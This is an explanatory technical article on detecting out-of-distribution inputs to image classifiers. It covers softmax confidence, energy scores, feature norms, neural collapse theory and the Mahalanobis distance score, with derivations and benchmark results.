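# Out-of-distribution detection from a classifier's features: Mahalanobis distance, energy scores and the clustering assumption

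## The detection task and the vocabulary of features

Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection is the task of deciding whether an input to a trained machine-learning model comes from the same distribution as the model's training data. Most research on it concerns image classifiers, networks that sort pictures into a fixed list of classes. An ordinary classifier must assign every input to one of its classes, so one whose only classes are cat and dog will label a photograph of an airplane as one or the other. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that it may do so with high confidence if the airplane shares the features that separate cats from dogs.

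Classifiers of this kind assume that test inputs follow the same distribution as the training inputs. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Salehi, Mirzaei and colleagues, 2021) calls this the closed-set assumption. It can easily fail in real use. *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) gives the examples of a food classifier whose users upload selfies and a self-driving car that should hand control to the driver when it encounters an object absent from its training data. A detector flags such inputs so that a person or a fallback system can deal with them. Many detectors need little beyond the classifier itself, because the numbers the classifier computes before choosing a label often differ between familiar and unfamiliar inputs.

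### From image to feature, logit and probability

It helps to cut the network in two. The first part, the feature extractor, comprises every layer except the last and turns an input x into a vector z of d numbers. That vector is the input's feature. The second part is a single linear layer. For each class c it holds a weight vector w_c, as long as z, and one further number b_c, the bias, and it computes

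f_c = w_c · z + b_c

where the dot product multiplies matching entries and adds up the results. The number f_c is the logit of class c, a raw score with no fixed scale that can be negative. The classifier's answer is the class with the largest logit. To get something that looks like a probability, the softmax function makes every logit positive with an exponential and divides by the total:

p_c = exp(f_c) / Σ_j exp(f_j)

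Logits of 4, 1 and 0, for instance, become probabilities of about 0.94, 0.05 and 0.02.

The last layer discards much of the information in the features. A ResNet-18, a common small image network, has features of 512 numbers, which the linear layer reduces to ten logits when there are ten classes. A feature can then move in at least 502 independent directions without changing any logit. Two inputs with identical logits may therefore have quite different features, which is one reason to build a detector on the features. But if two inputs have the same feature, they also have the same logits, and no score computed from either can separate them.

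### What counts as out of distribution

An in-distribution (ID) input comes from the distribution behind the classifier's training data, and an out-of-distribution (OOD) input comes from a different one. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2023) found no formal definition of OOD in earlier work, so they proposed one in *OpenOOD v1.5*, a widely used benchmark. Roughly, a distribution is OOD relative to a reference distribution if there are regions that contain arbitrarily close to all of its probability and almost none of the reference's. For example, pictures of cars are OOD relative to a dataset of animal pictures.

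In practice, the field distinguishes between semantic shift, in which new classes appear in the test data, and covariate shift, in which the classes stay the same but their appearance changes. *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* (2024) treats these as two independent axes. For example, a driving system trained on daytime images without bicycles faces a semantic shift when it encounters a bicycle, and a covariate shift when it sees familiar kinds of object at night.

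Most OOD detection targets only the first kind. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a blurry picture of a dog, which counts as ID because dogs are a known class, even though the picture strictly comes from a different distribution. The reasoning is that a good classifier should cope with blur, but even a robust one cannot name a class it does not have. Yang and colleagues allow exceptions for high-risk work such as medical imaging, where a model should perhaps refuse any input that deviates from its training data, whatever the cause.

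OOD inputs also differ in how far they are from the in-distribution data. *OpenOOD* (2022), the first version of the benchmark, used "near OOD" for datasets with only a semantic shift and "far OOD" for those that also had an obvious covariate shift. Humblot-Renaux, Franchi and colleagues (2025) keep that distinction in *COOkeD*. The distinction is harder to apply when the known classes are very diverse. For ImageNet, with its 1,000 classes, Zhang and colleagues abandoned sorting test sets by meaning and sorted them by how well existing detectors did on them. "Near" on ImageNet therefore partly means "hard", so a finding that detectors do worse on near OOD there follows to some extent from how the test sets were sorted.

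Papers tend to reuse the same test pairings. With CIFAR-10 (small pictures in ten classes, such as airplane, bird and truck) as ID, the usual near sets are CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet, and the far sets are MNIST (handwritten digits), SVHN (house numbers), Textures and Places365 (scenes). With ImageNet as ID, the near sets are SSB-hard and NINCO (5,879 hand-picked images), and the far sets are iNaturalist (plants), Textures and OpenImage-O. Some popular sets contain stray images of the known classes, which makes a detector look worse than it is.

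### Scores, thresholds and two measures

Nearly every detector computes a score S(x) for the input, accepts the input as ID if the score is above a threshold, and rejects it as OOD otherwise. Engineers can set the threshold from ID data alone, for example at the value that accepts 95% of held-out ID inputs. This is important since nobody has a representative sample of all possible OOD inputs.

A post-hoc detector computes its score from an already trained network, whereas other methods change the training. *One Model, Many Behaviors* (2026) argues that post-hoc detectors are practical because they leave the classifier's accuracy on known classes unchanged and suit large deployments where retraining is too expensive. *Fi-ImageNet-1k* (Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues, 2026) sorts 21 post-hoc detectors into those that use the logits, those that first alter the activations or weights, those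 that use the features, and hybrids.

Most comparisons use two measures, which a toy example can illustrate. Suppose a detector gives six ID inputs the scores 9.1, 8.4, 7.7, 6.9, 5.2 and 3.8, and four OOD inputs the scores 8.0, 4.5, 3.1 and 2.0.

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, equals the probability that a random ID input scores higher than a random OOD input. The six ID inputs and four OOD inputs form 24 pairs. Two ID scores exceed the highest OOD score, 8.0, five exceed 4.5, and all six exceed both 3.1 and 2.0. So 19 of the 24 pairs are correctly ordered, and the AUROC is 79%. A detector that assigned scores at random would get 50%.

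FPR95, the false positive rate at 95% true positive rate, is the share of OOD inputs that are wrongly accepted as ID when the threshold accepts 95% of the ID inputs. A lower FPR95 is better. With only six ID inputs, accepting at least 95% means accepting all of them, so the threshold drops to 3.8. The OOD scores 8.0 and 4.5 are above it, so the FPR95 is 2 out of 4, or 50%.

FPR95 depends heavily on the worst-scoring ID inputs. If the 3.8 were 1.9, as might happen if one ID photograph were unusual, AUROC would fall to 71% and FPR95 would jump to 100%. Large test sets reduce this effect but don't eliminate it. Rozumnyi and colleagues ran their detectors on a strong network, EVA02-L, and reported the best result for each test set. On an existing set called IN1k-OOD, the best AUROC was 83.3% and the best FPR95 was 48.2%. On their new set, 655 images from ImageNet's validation data that turned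 out to show none of ImageNet's classes, the best AUROC was slightly better, at 84.2%, but the best FPR95 was much worse, at 65.0%. The same network's best FPR95 was 16.9% on NINCO and 1.2% on iNaturalist's plants, so a figure is hard to interpret without knowing its test set.

The meaning of "false positive" depends on which class is called positive. Zhang and colleagues count OOD inputs as the positives, so their false positives are the ID inputs rejected when the detector catches 95% of the OOD ones. In the toy example, the threshold would have to rise above 8.0 to catch all four OOD inputs, which would also reject four of the six ID inputs, or 67%. AUROC is the same under either convention.

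Neither AUROC nor FPR95 depends on how common OOD inputs are. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) warned in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* that AUROC is less than ideal when the two groups differ greatly in size. If 100 of 10,000 inputs are OOD, a detector with an FPR95 of 50% rejects 50 of them along with 495 ID inputs (5% of 9,900), so fewer than one in ten rejected inputs is OOD.

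### Maximum softmax probability

Hendrycks and Gimpel proposed a baseline that uses the largest softmax probability as the score. An input counts as ID if the classifier is confident and as OOD otherwise. The method needs no extra data or computation, and nearly a decade later Humblot-Renaux and colleagues still describe it as a widely used baseline.

In the original experiments, the maximum softmax probability was a poor estimate of probability but ranked inputs fairly well. When Hendrycks and Gimpel fed random noise to a classifier of handwritten digits, its average confidence was 91%, even though the noise contained no digits. Real digits tended to get even higher confidence, and the AUROC between digits and noise was 90%. For a CIFAR-10 classifier, the AUROC between CIFAR-10 images and photographs of scenes was 95%.

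This score did worse in later tests. Zhang and colleagues measured average AUROCs of 88.0% on the near sets and 90.7% on the far sets with a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, and 76.0% and 85.2% with a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. On CIFAR-100 the order reversed, with 80.3% for near and 77.8% for far, so images that clearly differ from the training data are not always easier to detect. On the 655 images of Rozumnyi and colleagues, the score's FPR95 ranged from 70.5% to 85.8% across eight networks.

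Why should an unfamiliar input get a probability near 1 at all? If m is the class with the largest logit, dividing the top and bottom of the softmax formula by exp(f_m) gives

p_m = 1 / (1 + Σ_{j≠m} exp(f_j − f_m))

and only differences between logits remain. The softmax compares the known classes with one another. It contains no term for how well the best class fits in absolute terms. Logits of 12, 4 and 2 give a top probability of 0.9996, and so do logits of 8, 0 and −2, although every class has a lower score in the second case. Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, show this with real images. A CIFAR-10 picture and an SVHN house number got softmax confidences of 1.0 and 0.99 from the same network. Their negative energy, the logarithm of the summed exponentials of the logits, retains the overall level of the logits, and it was 11.19 for the CIFAR-10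 picture and 7.11 for the house number.

The exponential in the softmax makes matters worse by turning a modest lead in logits into near-certainty. With ten classes, a lead of 5 over each of the other nine gives a probability of 94%, and a lead of 10 gives 99.96%. Training pushes towards such leads because the standard loss, cross-entropy, is −log p_y, where y is the correct class, and once that class is ahead, scaling up all the logits lowers the loss further. *Mitigating Neural Network Overconfidence with Logit Normalization* (2022) traces overconfidence to this growth and illustrates it with an ID and an OOD example that both have a softmax confidence of 1.0.

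Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved that a large class of networks can become arbitrarily confident on inputs far from the training data. A network built from ReLU units, which replace negative numbers with zero, is piecewise linear, meaning that the input space divides into finitely many regions and within each the logits are linear functions of the input plus a constant. If an input is multiplied by an ever larger factor, it eventually stays in one region, where the gaps between logits grow in proportion to the factor and the top probability tends to 1. This happens for almost every input direction, under a mild condition on the weights. Hein et al. acknowledge that the theorem does not apply directly to images, because pixel values have a fixed range.

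The score also fails on some ID pictures. When two known classes look alike, the classifier splits its probability between them on an ambiguous picture, which then gets a low score. Li and colleagues describe both failures as a confusion between uncertainty about which label is right and uncertainty about whether any label is right.

### Means, covariances and norms

Detectors that use the features need a description of where the training features lie. The simplest is the class mean μ_c, the entry-by-entry average of the feature vectors of all training examples of class c. The mean is a point in the same d-dimensional space, though it may not be the feature vector of any image. An input whose feature vector lies far from every class mean is a candidate for rejection.

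Whether a distance counts as large depends on the spread of the training features, which a covariance matrix describes. This d × d matrix has the variance of each feature entry on its diagonal, and its other cells record how pairs of entries vary together. From it one can compute the spread along any direction. A distance of 3 is ordinary in a direction where the training features have a standard deviation of 3, but very unusual where the standard deviation is 0.5. This is why the first Mahalanobis detector, from 2018, measured distance relative to the spread.

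The norm ‖z‖ of a feature z is its length, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. It affects every logit, because w_c · z equals ‖w_c‖ times ‖z‖ times the cosine of the angle between the two vectors. If we ignore biases, doubling a feature's length without changing its direction doubles every gap between logits, so the softmax confidence can rise even though the feature is no better aligned with any class's weight vector. Euclidean distance to a class mean depends on both length and direction, whereas cosine similarity, which some detectors use instead, depends only on direction.

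## Why known classes form clusters and where unfamiliar inputs fall

Training with the cross-entropy loss gathers the features of each class around the class mean, even though the loss has no term for the distance between two features. The gradient of the loss with respect to a feature shows why.

### How the loss pulls a class together

Take one training example with feature z and correct class y. Its loss is −log p_y, and the derivative of that loss with respect to the logit f_c is p_c − 1[y=c], where 1[y=c] equals 1 for the correct class and 0 for every other. Because f_c = w_c · z + b_c, the chain rule gives

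∂L/∂z = Σ_c (p_c − 1[y=c]) w_c

Training moves against the gradient, so the push on the feature is

−∂L/∂z = (1 − p_y) w_y − Σ_{c≠y} p_c w_c

The first term points along the weight vector of the correct class. The other terms point away from the weight vectors of the wrong classes, each in proportion to the probability that class receives. In the earlier example with logits of 4, 1 and 0, the push is 0.064 w_1 − 0.047 w_2 − 0.017 w_3 if the first class is correct. If the second is correct, the push is far stronger, at −0.936 w_1 + 0.953 w_2 − 0.017 w_3.

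The push on every example of class y includes a term in w_y. The other terms vary from picture to picture, but they matter less as the classes become more evenly spread. If the wrong classes all get the same probability and the weight vectors sum to zero, the push becomes (1 − p_y) · C/(C − 1) · w_y for C classes, which lies exactly along w_y. Training also moves the weight vectors. The derivative of the loss with respect to w_c is (p_c − 1[y=c]) z, so an example of class y moves w_y towards its own feature z and the other weight vectors away from it.

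The optimizer changes weights that all examples share, so each feature moves only roughly in the direction that the loss pushes it. That push lies entirely within the span of the final layer's weight vectors. The features of two dog pictures can therefore differ in any direction that leaves the logits unchanged, and the loss alone does nothing to reduce those differences. Weight decay, a standard penalty on large weights, can reduce some of this variation.

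The loss also tends to lengthen features. *Angular Visual Hardness* (2019) explains for two classes that once the angle favors the right class, lengthening the feature is the easy way to scale up the logits. Suppose both weight vectors have length 1 and their cosines with the feature z are 0.8 for the right class and 0.2 for the other. The right class then gets a probability of 95.3% if z has length 5 and 99.75% if it has length 10.

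### Neural collapse

If training continues long after the network classifies nearly every training picture correctly, the clusters become very regular. Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020) named this neural collapse in *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*. They trained 480 networks of three common designs (VGG, ResNet and DenseNet) on seven image datasets ranging from MNIST to ImageNet, for 300 or 350 passes through the data. The "terminal phase" in the title starts when the training error reaches practically zero. The loss keeps falling after that because the probabilities of the correct classes can still rise toward 1.

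They described four patterns. In the formulas below, μ_G is the global mean (the average feature of all training examples) and m_c = μ_c − μ_G is the centred mean of class c.

The first, NC1, is that each class shrinks to a point. The within-class covariance, which averages over all training examples, vanishes:

Σ_W = Ave (z − μ_c)(z − μ_c)ᵀ → 0

NC2 concerns how these points lie relative to one another. The centred means approach equal lengths, and every pair approaches the same angle:

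‖m_c‖ − ‖m_c′‖ → 0 and cos(m_c, m_c′) → −1/(C − 1) for c ≠ c′

NC3, or self-duality, is that each weight vector ends up pointing along the centred mean of its class, as one might expect from their mutual attraction:

w_c/‖w_c‖ − m_c/‖m_c‖ → 0

Papyan and colleagues state this for all classes at once, and in their version the ratio of the two lengths is also the same for every class.

Finally, NC4 says that the network's answer becomes the class with the nearest mean:

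argmax_c (w_c · z + b_c) → argmin_c ‖z − μ_c‖

NC4 follows from the other patterns. The squared distance from a feature to a class mean expands to

‖z − μ_c‖² = ‖z − μ_G‖² − 2 m_c · (z − μ_G) + ‖m_c‖²

The first term is the same for every class, and the last term is too under NC2, so the nearest mean is the one with the largest m_c · (z − μ_G). Under NC3, the logits rank the classes by the same quantity if the biases offset the global mean. Papyan and colleagues proved that the best last layer for fully collapsed features has such biases.

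Their measure of NC1, Tr(Σ_W Σ_B†)/C, compares the spread within classes with the spread between them, but only along directions in which the class means differ. Here Σ_B is the covariance of the class means and † denotes a pseudo-inverse. The measure can be near zero even when features vary considerably in the remaining directions, which several detectors use.

### The simplex arrangement

The arrangement in NC2 is called a simplex equiangular tight frame (simplex ETF). Its angle follows from a short calculation. If all classes have equally many examples, the centred means sum to zero. Let each have length R and let every pair have the cosine t. The squared length of the sum is then

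0 = C R² + C(C − 1) R² t

so t = −1/(C − 1). No equally spaced arrangement can do better, because a lower cosine would make the squared length negative.

| Classes | Cosine between centred means | Angle | Dimensions needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | −1/2 | 120° | 2 |
| 10 | −1/9 | 96.4° | 9 |
| 100 | −1/99 | 90.6° | 99 |
| 1,000 | −1/999 | 90.06° | 999 |

Three class means form an equilateral triangle in a plane and four form a tetrahedron. With many classes, the centred means are almost perpendicular.

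The last column of the table follows from which linear combinations of the centred means equal zero. If Σ_c a_c m_c = 0, taking the dot product with any m_k and using the common cosine shows that a_k equals the average of all the coefficients. This holds for every k, so all the coefficients are equal. The zero sum is therefore the only linear relation between the C vectors, up to scaling, and they span exactly C − 1 dimensions.

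Ten classes thus occupy 9 of a ResNet-18's 512 dimensions. ImageNet's 1,000 classes need 999, but Kim and Yoon (2026) point out in *MahaVar* that ViT-B, a vision transformer (a network that processes a picture as a sequence of patches), has only 768. They attribute the weaker separation of ID and OOD inputs that they measured on such networks to this shortage.

The shortage of dimensions rules out an exact simplex, but it doesn't have to bring the classes noticeably closer together. If we divide 768 dimensions into 232 mutually perpendicular subspaces of three or four dimensions each and place a small simplex in each, we get 1,000 equally long vectors with no two less than 90° apart. In the full simplex, every pair would be 90.06° apart. Training may produce a much less regular arrangement.

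With the class means arranged in a simplex, an input whose feature falls at the global mean would be easy to detect, because it is at distance R from every class mean, while a fully collapsed training feature is at distance 0 from its own class mean. Two class means are R√(2C/(C − 1)) apart, or about 1.49R for ten classes.

### Why collapse is a natural end point

Much of the theory of neural collapse uses the unconstrained-features model, which treats the feature of each training example as a free variable, as if the network could assign any feature to any picture. A common version minimizes the cross-entropy plus a penalty on the squared lengths of the features and weight vectors. *Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning* (Hui, Belkin and Nakkiran, 2022) reviews papers that use the model to prove collapse on the training set.

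NC1 holds in that version because, with the last layer fixed, replacing all the features of one class with their average lowers the sum of the cross-entropy and the penalty unless the features were already identical. Cross-entropy is convex in z, so the loss at the average is no higher than the average of the losses. The penalty falls because the squared length of an average is smaller than the average squared length when the features differ. At the minimum, then, all the features of a class must be at a single point. The penalty acts in every direction, including those in which the cross-entropy does not change.

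However, the model does not include the images themselves. Because it lets features take any value, it can be used to explain how a network could fit its training examples, but not to predict where the features of a new image from a known class will fall, let alone those of an image from an unknown class.

### Training features converge to the weight vectors

Liu and Qin combined two of the four patterns into a result that links the clusters directly to the classifier's last layer. In *Detecting Out-of-distribution through the Lens of Neural Collapse* (Liu and Qin, 2023), they prove that if NC1 and NC3 hold, every training feature of class c satisfies

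z − μ_G → λ w_c, with λ = ‖m_c‖/‖w_c‖

The proof has four steps:

1. The trace of Σ_W is the average squared distance between training features and their class means. It tends to zero by NC1. None of the finitely many terms in the average can be negative, so each one tends to zero and z − μ_c → 0 for every training example.
2. Write z − μ_G as (z − μ_c) + m_c and divide by ‖m_c‖. As long as the centred mean does not itself shrink to zero, this gives (z − μ_G)/‖m_c‖ − m_c/‖m_c‖ → 0.
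3. NC3 states that w_c/‖w_c‖ − m_c/‖m_c‖ → 0.
4. By the triangle inequality, the distance between (z − μ_G)/‖m_c‖ and w_c/‖w_c‖ is at most the sum of the lengths of the two differences in steps 2 and 3. Both tend to zero, so this distance does too. Multiplying by ‖m_c‖ gives the result.

A detector can therefore use the last layer to find where each cluster should lie, without storing any training features. It must subtract the global mean from the features it compares. ReLU features, for example, are never negative, so their global mean is usually far from the origin and the uncentred features of different classes point in similar directions.

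### Collapse on test inputs

The results so far concern training examples, but a deployed detector receives new inputs. Hui and colleagues distinguished two ways collapse could extend to them. In strong test collapse, every new input would land on the point of its correct class. This is unachievable in practice because their definition covers training sets of any size, so even a network trained on ten pictures would have to classify new pictures as well as the best possible classifier. In weak test collapse, every new input would land on one of the C points, though possibly the wrong one. This is conceivable, but a network would have to map a continuous range of pictures to a few exact points.

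They then looked for both kinds in ResNet, DenseNet and VGG networks trained on five small-image datasets until the training loss was close to zero. They divided the average squared distance of features from their class mean by the average squared distance of the class means from the global mean, which gives a ratio that counts variation in every direction. This ratio usually approached zero on the training sets, although VGG networks on CIFAR-10 and STL-10 kept some variation. It did not become negligible on the test sets in any setting.

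When Hui and colleagues increased the number of CIFAR-10 training images for a ResNet-18 from 12,500 to 50,000, the test features formed tighter clusters and the training features formed looser ones. They trained each network for a finite time, and they expect the variation within each training cluster to reach zero at every dataset size if training continued forever.

In a long-trained network, training features lie closer to their class mean than the features of new in-distribution inputs do. A threshold that accepts 95% of the training features would therefore reject more than 5% of new in-distribution inputs, so engineers need held-out data to set it.

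Detectors can still work without full collapse. In experiments by Papyan and colleagues, the share of test images for which the network's predicted class differed from the class with the nearest training mean tended towards zero, so NC4 held on new inputs even where NC1 does not. Kim and Yoon therefore replaced NC1 with the weaker assumption that every ID feature lies within a radius ε of its class mean, where ε is less than half the distance K between two class means. Each feature is then at least K − ε from every other class mean. Since K − ε is greater than ε, the feature's own class mean is still the nearest.

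The clustering assumption is about ID inputs, and nothing in training guarantees it. A misclassified test image violates it if the image's feature lies closest to the wrong class mean. Still, the assumption has some support as a description of typical inputs. For ResNet-18 networks trained on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, Kim and Yoon sorted each test input's Mahalanobis distances to all the class means. ID inputs tended to have one small distance followed by a plateau of large ones. For OOD inputs, the smallest distance stood out less.

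Very tight clusters may also have a drawback. Hui and colleagues trained a network to separate two broad groups of CIFAR-10 classes, animals and objects, and then fine-tuned it to recognize the eight individual classes. Networks whose features had collapsed more before fine-tuning reached lower final accuracy. Collapse erases differences within a class that the original task did not require, and a detector may need some of those differences to recognize that an animal is unfamiliar.

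### What the theorem leaves open about unfamiliar inputs

Neither the premises nor the conclusion of Liu and Qin's theorem mention OOD inputs. Ordinary training never computes the loss on such inputs, so the function that produces their features is fitted only to other images. In principle, that function could map an unfamiliar image anywhere, including the middle of a known cluster.

Liu and Qin therefore also hypothesize that OOD features align less well with the weight vector of the predicted class than ID features do, and that OOD features lie closer to the origin. The first hypothesis is a natural guess, because training pulled only the features of the training classes towards those vectors. For the second, they argue that ID features must be long enough to form a simplex, a constraint that doesn't apply to OOD features.

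The argument about length is weaker than it looks, because NC2 makes the centred means equally long but sets no minimum length, since a simplex ETF can have any scale. The simplex is also centred on the global mean, while the feature norm measures distance from the origin. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *EPA*, follow the geometry more closely. They infer from NC1 and NC2 that training features lie at a nearly constant distance from the global mean, and say only that OOD features may lack this property.

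Liu and Qin tested the first hypothesis by tracking a ResNet-18 as it trained on CIFAR-10, with SVHN's house numbers as OOD inputs. At each stage, they averaged the cosine between the centred feature and the weight vector of the predicted class. The average was higher for ID test images than for house numbers from early in training, well before any full collapse. By epoch 50 of 100, their detector, which builds on this cosine, had an AUROC of 94.4%, compared with 91.3% for softmax confidence.

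This result comes from one network and one far OOD set, and a gap between averages is little guide to how much two groups overlap. On an ImageNet ResNet-50, the cosine alone gave an AUROC of 91.4% for Textures but only 65.8% for SSB-hard, one of the near sets. The hypothesis held on average for all five ImageNet test sets, though by a small margin on the hardest.

Researchers also disagree about the overall shape of the OOD features. Huang, Li and colleagues observed in *Feature Space Singularity for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2020) that OOD features concentrate around a single point, and they used the distance from that point as a score. Wu, Yu and colleagues describe OOD features as scattered haphazardly in *Pursuing Feature Separation Based on Neural Collapse for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2024). When they projected the features of a network trained on CIFAR-10 onto the weight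 vectors of two classes, images of house numbers were partly mixed in with the ID images.

### Why unfamiliar inputs often have short features

Many researchers have found that OOD features have smaller norms than ID features. For example, Vaze and colleagues trained a VGG network on six of CIFAR-10's classes and found that features had much smaller norms for images of the other four.

The simplest explanation is that training with cross-entropy increases the feature norms of the training images more than those of unseen images. *Block Selection Method for Using Feature Norm in Out-of-distribution Detection* (2022) gives this explanation but adds that unrecognizable or deliberately manipulated images can also activate a network strongly.

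Park, Chai and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Feature Norm for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, showed that this explanation is incomplete. With weight decay, the overall feature norm can fall during training while the gap between ID and OOD inputs remains clear. They proposed that the norm is a kind of classifier confidence.

Their argument concerns the L1 norm ‖a‖₁, the sum of the absolute values of the entries, for the features a in a hidden layer of a simple ReLU-type network. The final logits are C(x) a, where the matrix C(x) depends on the input. Replacing each entry of C(x) with +1 if it is positive and −1 otherwise gives a "hidden classifier" with logits b_k · a, where b_k is the k-th row of signs. If the signs in b_y, the row for class y, match those of the nonzero entries of a, then b_y · a adds up their absolute values and equals ‖a‖₁. For a = (3, 0.5, 0) and b_y = (+1,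 +1, −1), both are 3.5, while a class with signs (+1, −1, −1) gets 2.5. No class's logit can exceed the norm, so when the signs match, the norm is the hidden classifier's largest logit.

Training tends to bring the signs into agreement. In a five-layer network trained on CIFAR-10, Park and colleagues saw the mismatch in signs shrink along with the difference between the norm and the largest hidden logit. This turns the question about norms into one about confidence without answering it. In their theorem about OOD inputs, Park and colleagues assume that the largest hidden logit is sufficiently small, relying on earlier theory that has its own conditions. As Hein and colleagues showed for ReLU networks, confidence can be high far from the training data.

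They also trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 with the real classes, with random binary labels, with a separate class for every image, and with one label for everything. The norm separated OOD images from the training images in every case except the last, so training requires more than one class, but the classes need not be meaningful. With random labels, the norm did not separate OOD images from ID test images. It did so only when images with the same label were related in content, as with real classes or with altered copies of one picture. A large norm can therefore be a sign that the network has memorized a particular image, and it is useful for detection only if the network has also learned what the images of a class have in common.

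### The familiarity hypothesis

In *The Familiarity Hypothesis*, Dietterich and Guyer (2022) treat each entry of a feature vector as a detector for a visual pattern, positive when the pattern is present and zero otherwise. A new kind of object contains fewer of the patterns used to recognize the known classes, so fewer entries are active. This reduces the vector's norm and lowers the largest logit. According to the hypothesis, out-of-distribution detection based on the largest logit works mainly because familiar patterns are absent, and hardly at all because the network detects something new.

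In a network trained on six CIFAR-10 classes, the feature vectors of images from those classes had about ten entries above 1, while those of images from the other four classes had about six. A two-dimensional map of the features showed six clusters arranged around a middle region, where most images from the new classes fell. The map was made with UMAP, which preserves neighborhoods better than distances, so the count is stronger evidence than the map.

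Their main experiment tested whether the missing activity comes from the object. They trained a classifier on eight classes from PASCAL VOC, a dataset that includes object outlines, and held out seven others. The known classes included dog and train, and the held-out ones included cat and bus. In each picture of a known class, they then blurred the object and left the background sharp. An entry must respond to the object if blurring lowered its value, and to the object's absence if blurring raised it. If the hypothesis is right, an unfamiliar object should affect the logit much as blurring a familiar one does.

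Of the 857 held-out pictures, the one with the lowest top logit fits this prediction. That logit was about 7.5 lower than for an average picture of the predicted class. Entries that respond to the object and count in favor of the class accounted for 6.2 of the drop. Entries that respond to the object's absence and count against the class accounted for another 1.1, and all the others contributed less than 0.2. The first group of entries also explained nearly all the variation in the score across the whole set. Blurring preserves an object's outline, so the experiment may have missed entries that respond only to shape.

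In the same data, the held-out pictures that the classifier scored as least novel had *more* activity in the entries that favor the predicted class than an average picture of that class. Detection will miss an unfamiliar object that has enough familiar parts, however strange its other parts are. *From Coarse to Fine-Grained Open-Set Recognition* (2024) uses the term "familiarity trap" for this tendency to confidently confuse new classes with similar known ones.

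Rabinowitz, Cruz and colleagues (2025), in *COSTARR*, argue that a network's features contain some information about what is new in an input, but that the last layer suppresses it. Small weights in that layer help separate the known classes by damping feature entries that are irrelevant to them, but those entries may carry the information that distinguishes known from unknown. Based on this "attenuation hypothesis", they propose a score that combines the features before and after multiplication by the weights. Removing either part made detection worse, which suggests that the absence of familiar patterns is not the only usable signal.

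### Networks in which a short feature misleads

How well the norm separates ID from OOD inputs varies between networks. When Liu and Qin added the L1 norm to an angle-based score, average AUROC rose by about 4 points on an ImageNet ResNet-50, by 2 on Swin v2 and by 0.4 on ViT-B (both transformers), but did not improve on a CIFAR-10 ResNet-18. The norm did help separate ID images from house numbers on a different CIFAR-10 ResNet-18 that they had trained themselves, so its usefulness can differ even between networks with the same design and training classes.

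In *Mahalanobis++* (2025), Müller and Hein correct the Mahalanobis score by rescaling features to equal length. They report behavior that "violates basic assumptions" of norm-based detectors such as that of Park and colleagues, and suggest that such detectors may need specially trained networks. On a Swin v2 network, the feature norm correlated strongly with the uncorrected Mahalanobis score, and OOD inputs with short features tended to escape detection. As they artificially shortened the OOD features, the detector accepted more of them, until it accepted all of them at about half the original length.

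## The Mahalanobis distance score

The Mahalanobis distance measures how far a point is from a mean relative to the spread of the data in each direction. The statistician P. C. Mahalanobis introduced it in 1936. *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2018) used it to build a detector for neural networks, which scores an input by the distance from its feature to the nearest class mean. New detectors, such as Kim and Yoon's, still start from this score.

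### From Gaussian classes to a softmax classifier

Suppose that the features of each class c follow a multivariate Gaussian distribution with mean μ_c, and that all classes have the same covariance matrix Σ. The density of a feature z in class c is then

p(z | c) = K exp(−½ d_c²(z)), with d_c²(z) = (z − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ_c)

Here d_c² is the squared Mahalanobis distance, and the constant K is the same for every class because all classes share Σ. If Σ is diagonal, d_c² is the sum of the squared differences between the entries of z and μ_c, each divided by the variance of that entry.

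Let β_c be the share of inputs that belong to class c. Bayes' rule gives the probability of the class once the feature is known:

p(c | z) = β_c exp(−½ d_c²(z)) / Σ_j β_j exp(−½ d_j²(z))

(The Σ before the index j is a sum, not the covariance matrix.) Multiplying out the squared distance gives

d_c²(z) = zᵀΣ⁻¹z − 2 μ_cᵀΣ⁻¹z + μ_cᵀΣ⁻¹μ_c

The term zᵀΣ⁻¹z does not depend on the class. It appears in the numerator and in every part of the denominator, so it cancels, which leaves

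p(c | z) = exp(w_c · z + b_c) / Σ_j exp(w_j · z + b_j)

w_c = Σ⁻¹μ_c and b_c = −½ μ_cᵀΣ⁻¹μ_c + log β_c

This has exactly the form of a network's last layer followed by a softmax. The model, which statisticians call linear discriminant analysis, needs the shared covariance. If each class had its own matrix Σ_c, the terms zᵀΣ_c⁻¹z would differ between classes and the logits would be quadratic in z.

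The term that cancels is the one that matters for detection. Substituting w_c and b_c back into the squared distance gives

d_c²(z) = zᵀΣ⁻¹z − 2 (w_c · z + b_c) + 2 log β_c

If all classes are equally common, the nearest class mean belongs to the class with the largest logit, so the distance and the softmax give the same label. But the distance also contains the term zᵀΣ⁻¹z, which cancels out of the softmax and grows as the feature moves away from the origin in any direction.

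### Why the derivation does not run backwards

Because Gaussian classes with a shared covariance lead to a softmax classifier, Lee and colleagues suggested that the features of a trained softmax classifier "might also follow" such Gaussians.

The converse does not follow, because a softmax classifier fixes only how the class densities compare with one another at each point, and they need not be Gaussian. Multiplying them all by the same positive function of z, then rescaling each to integrate to 1, changes the biases but not the weight vectors. *Estimation of Non-Normalized Mixture Models and Clustering Using Deep Representation* (2018) accordingly treats the model implied by a softmax output as an exponential family, a broad class of distributions that includes the Gaussian.

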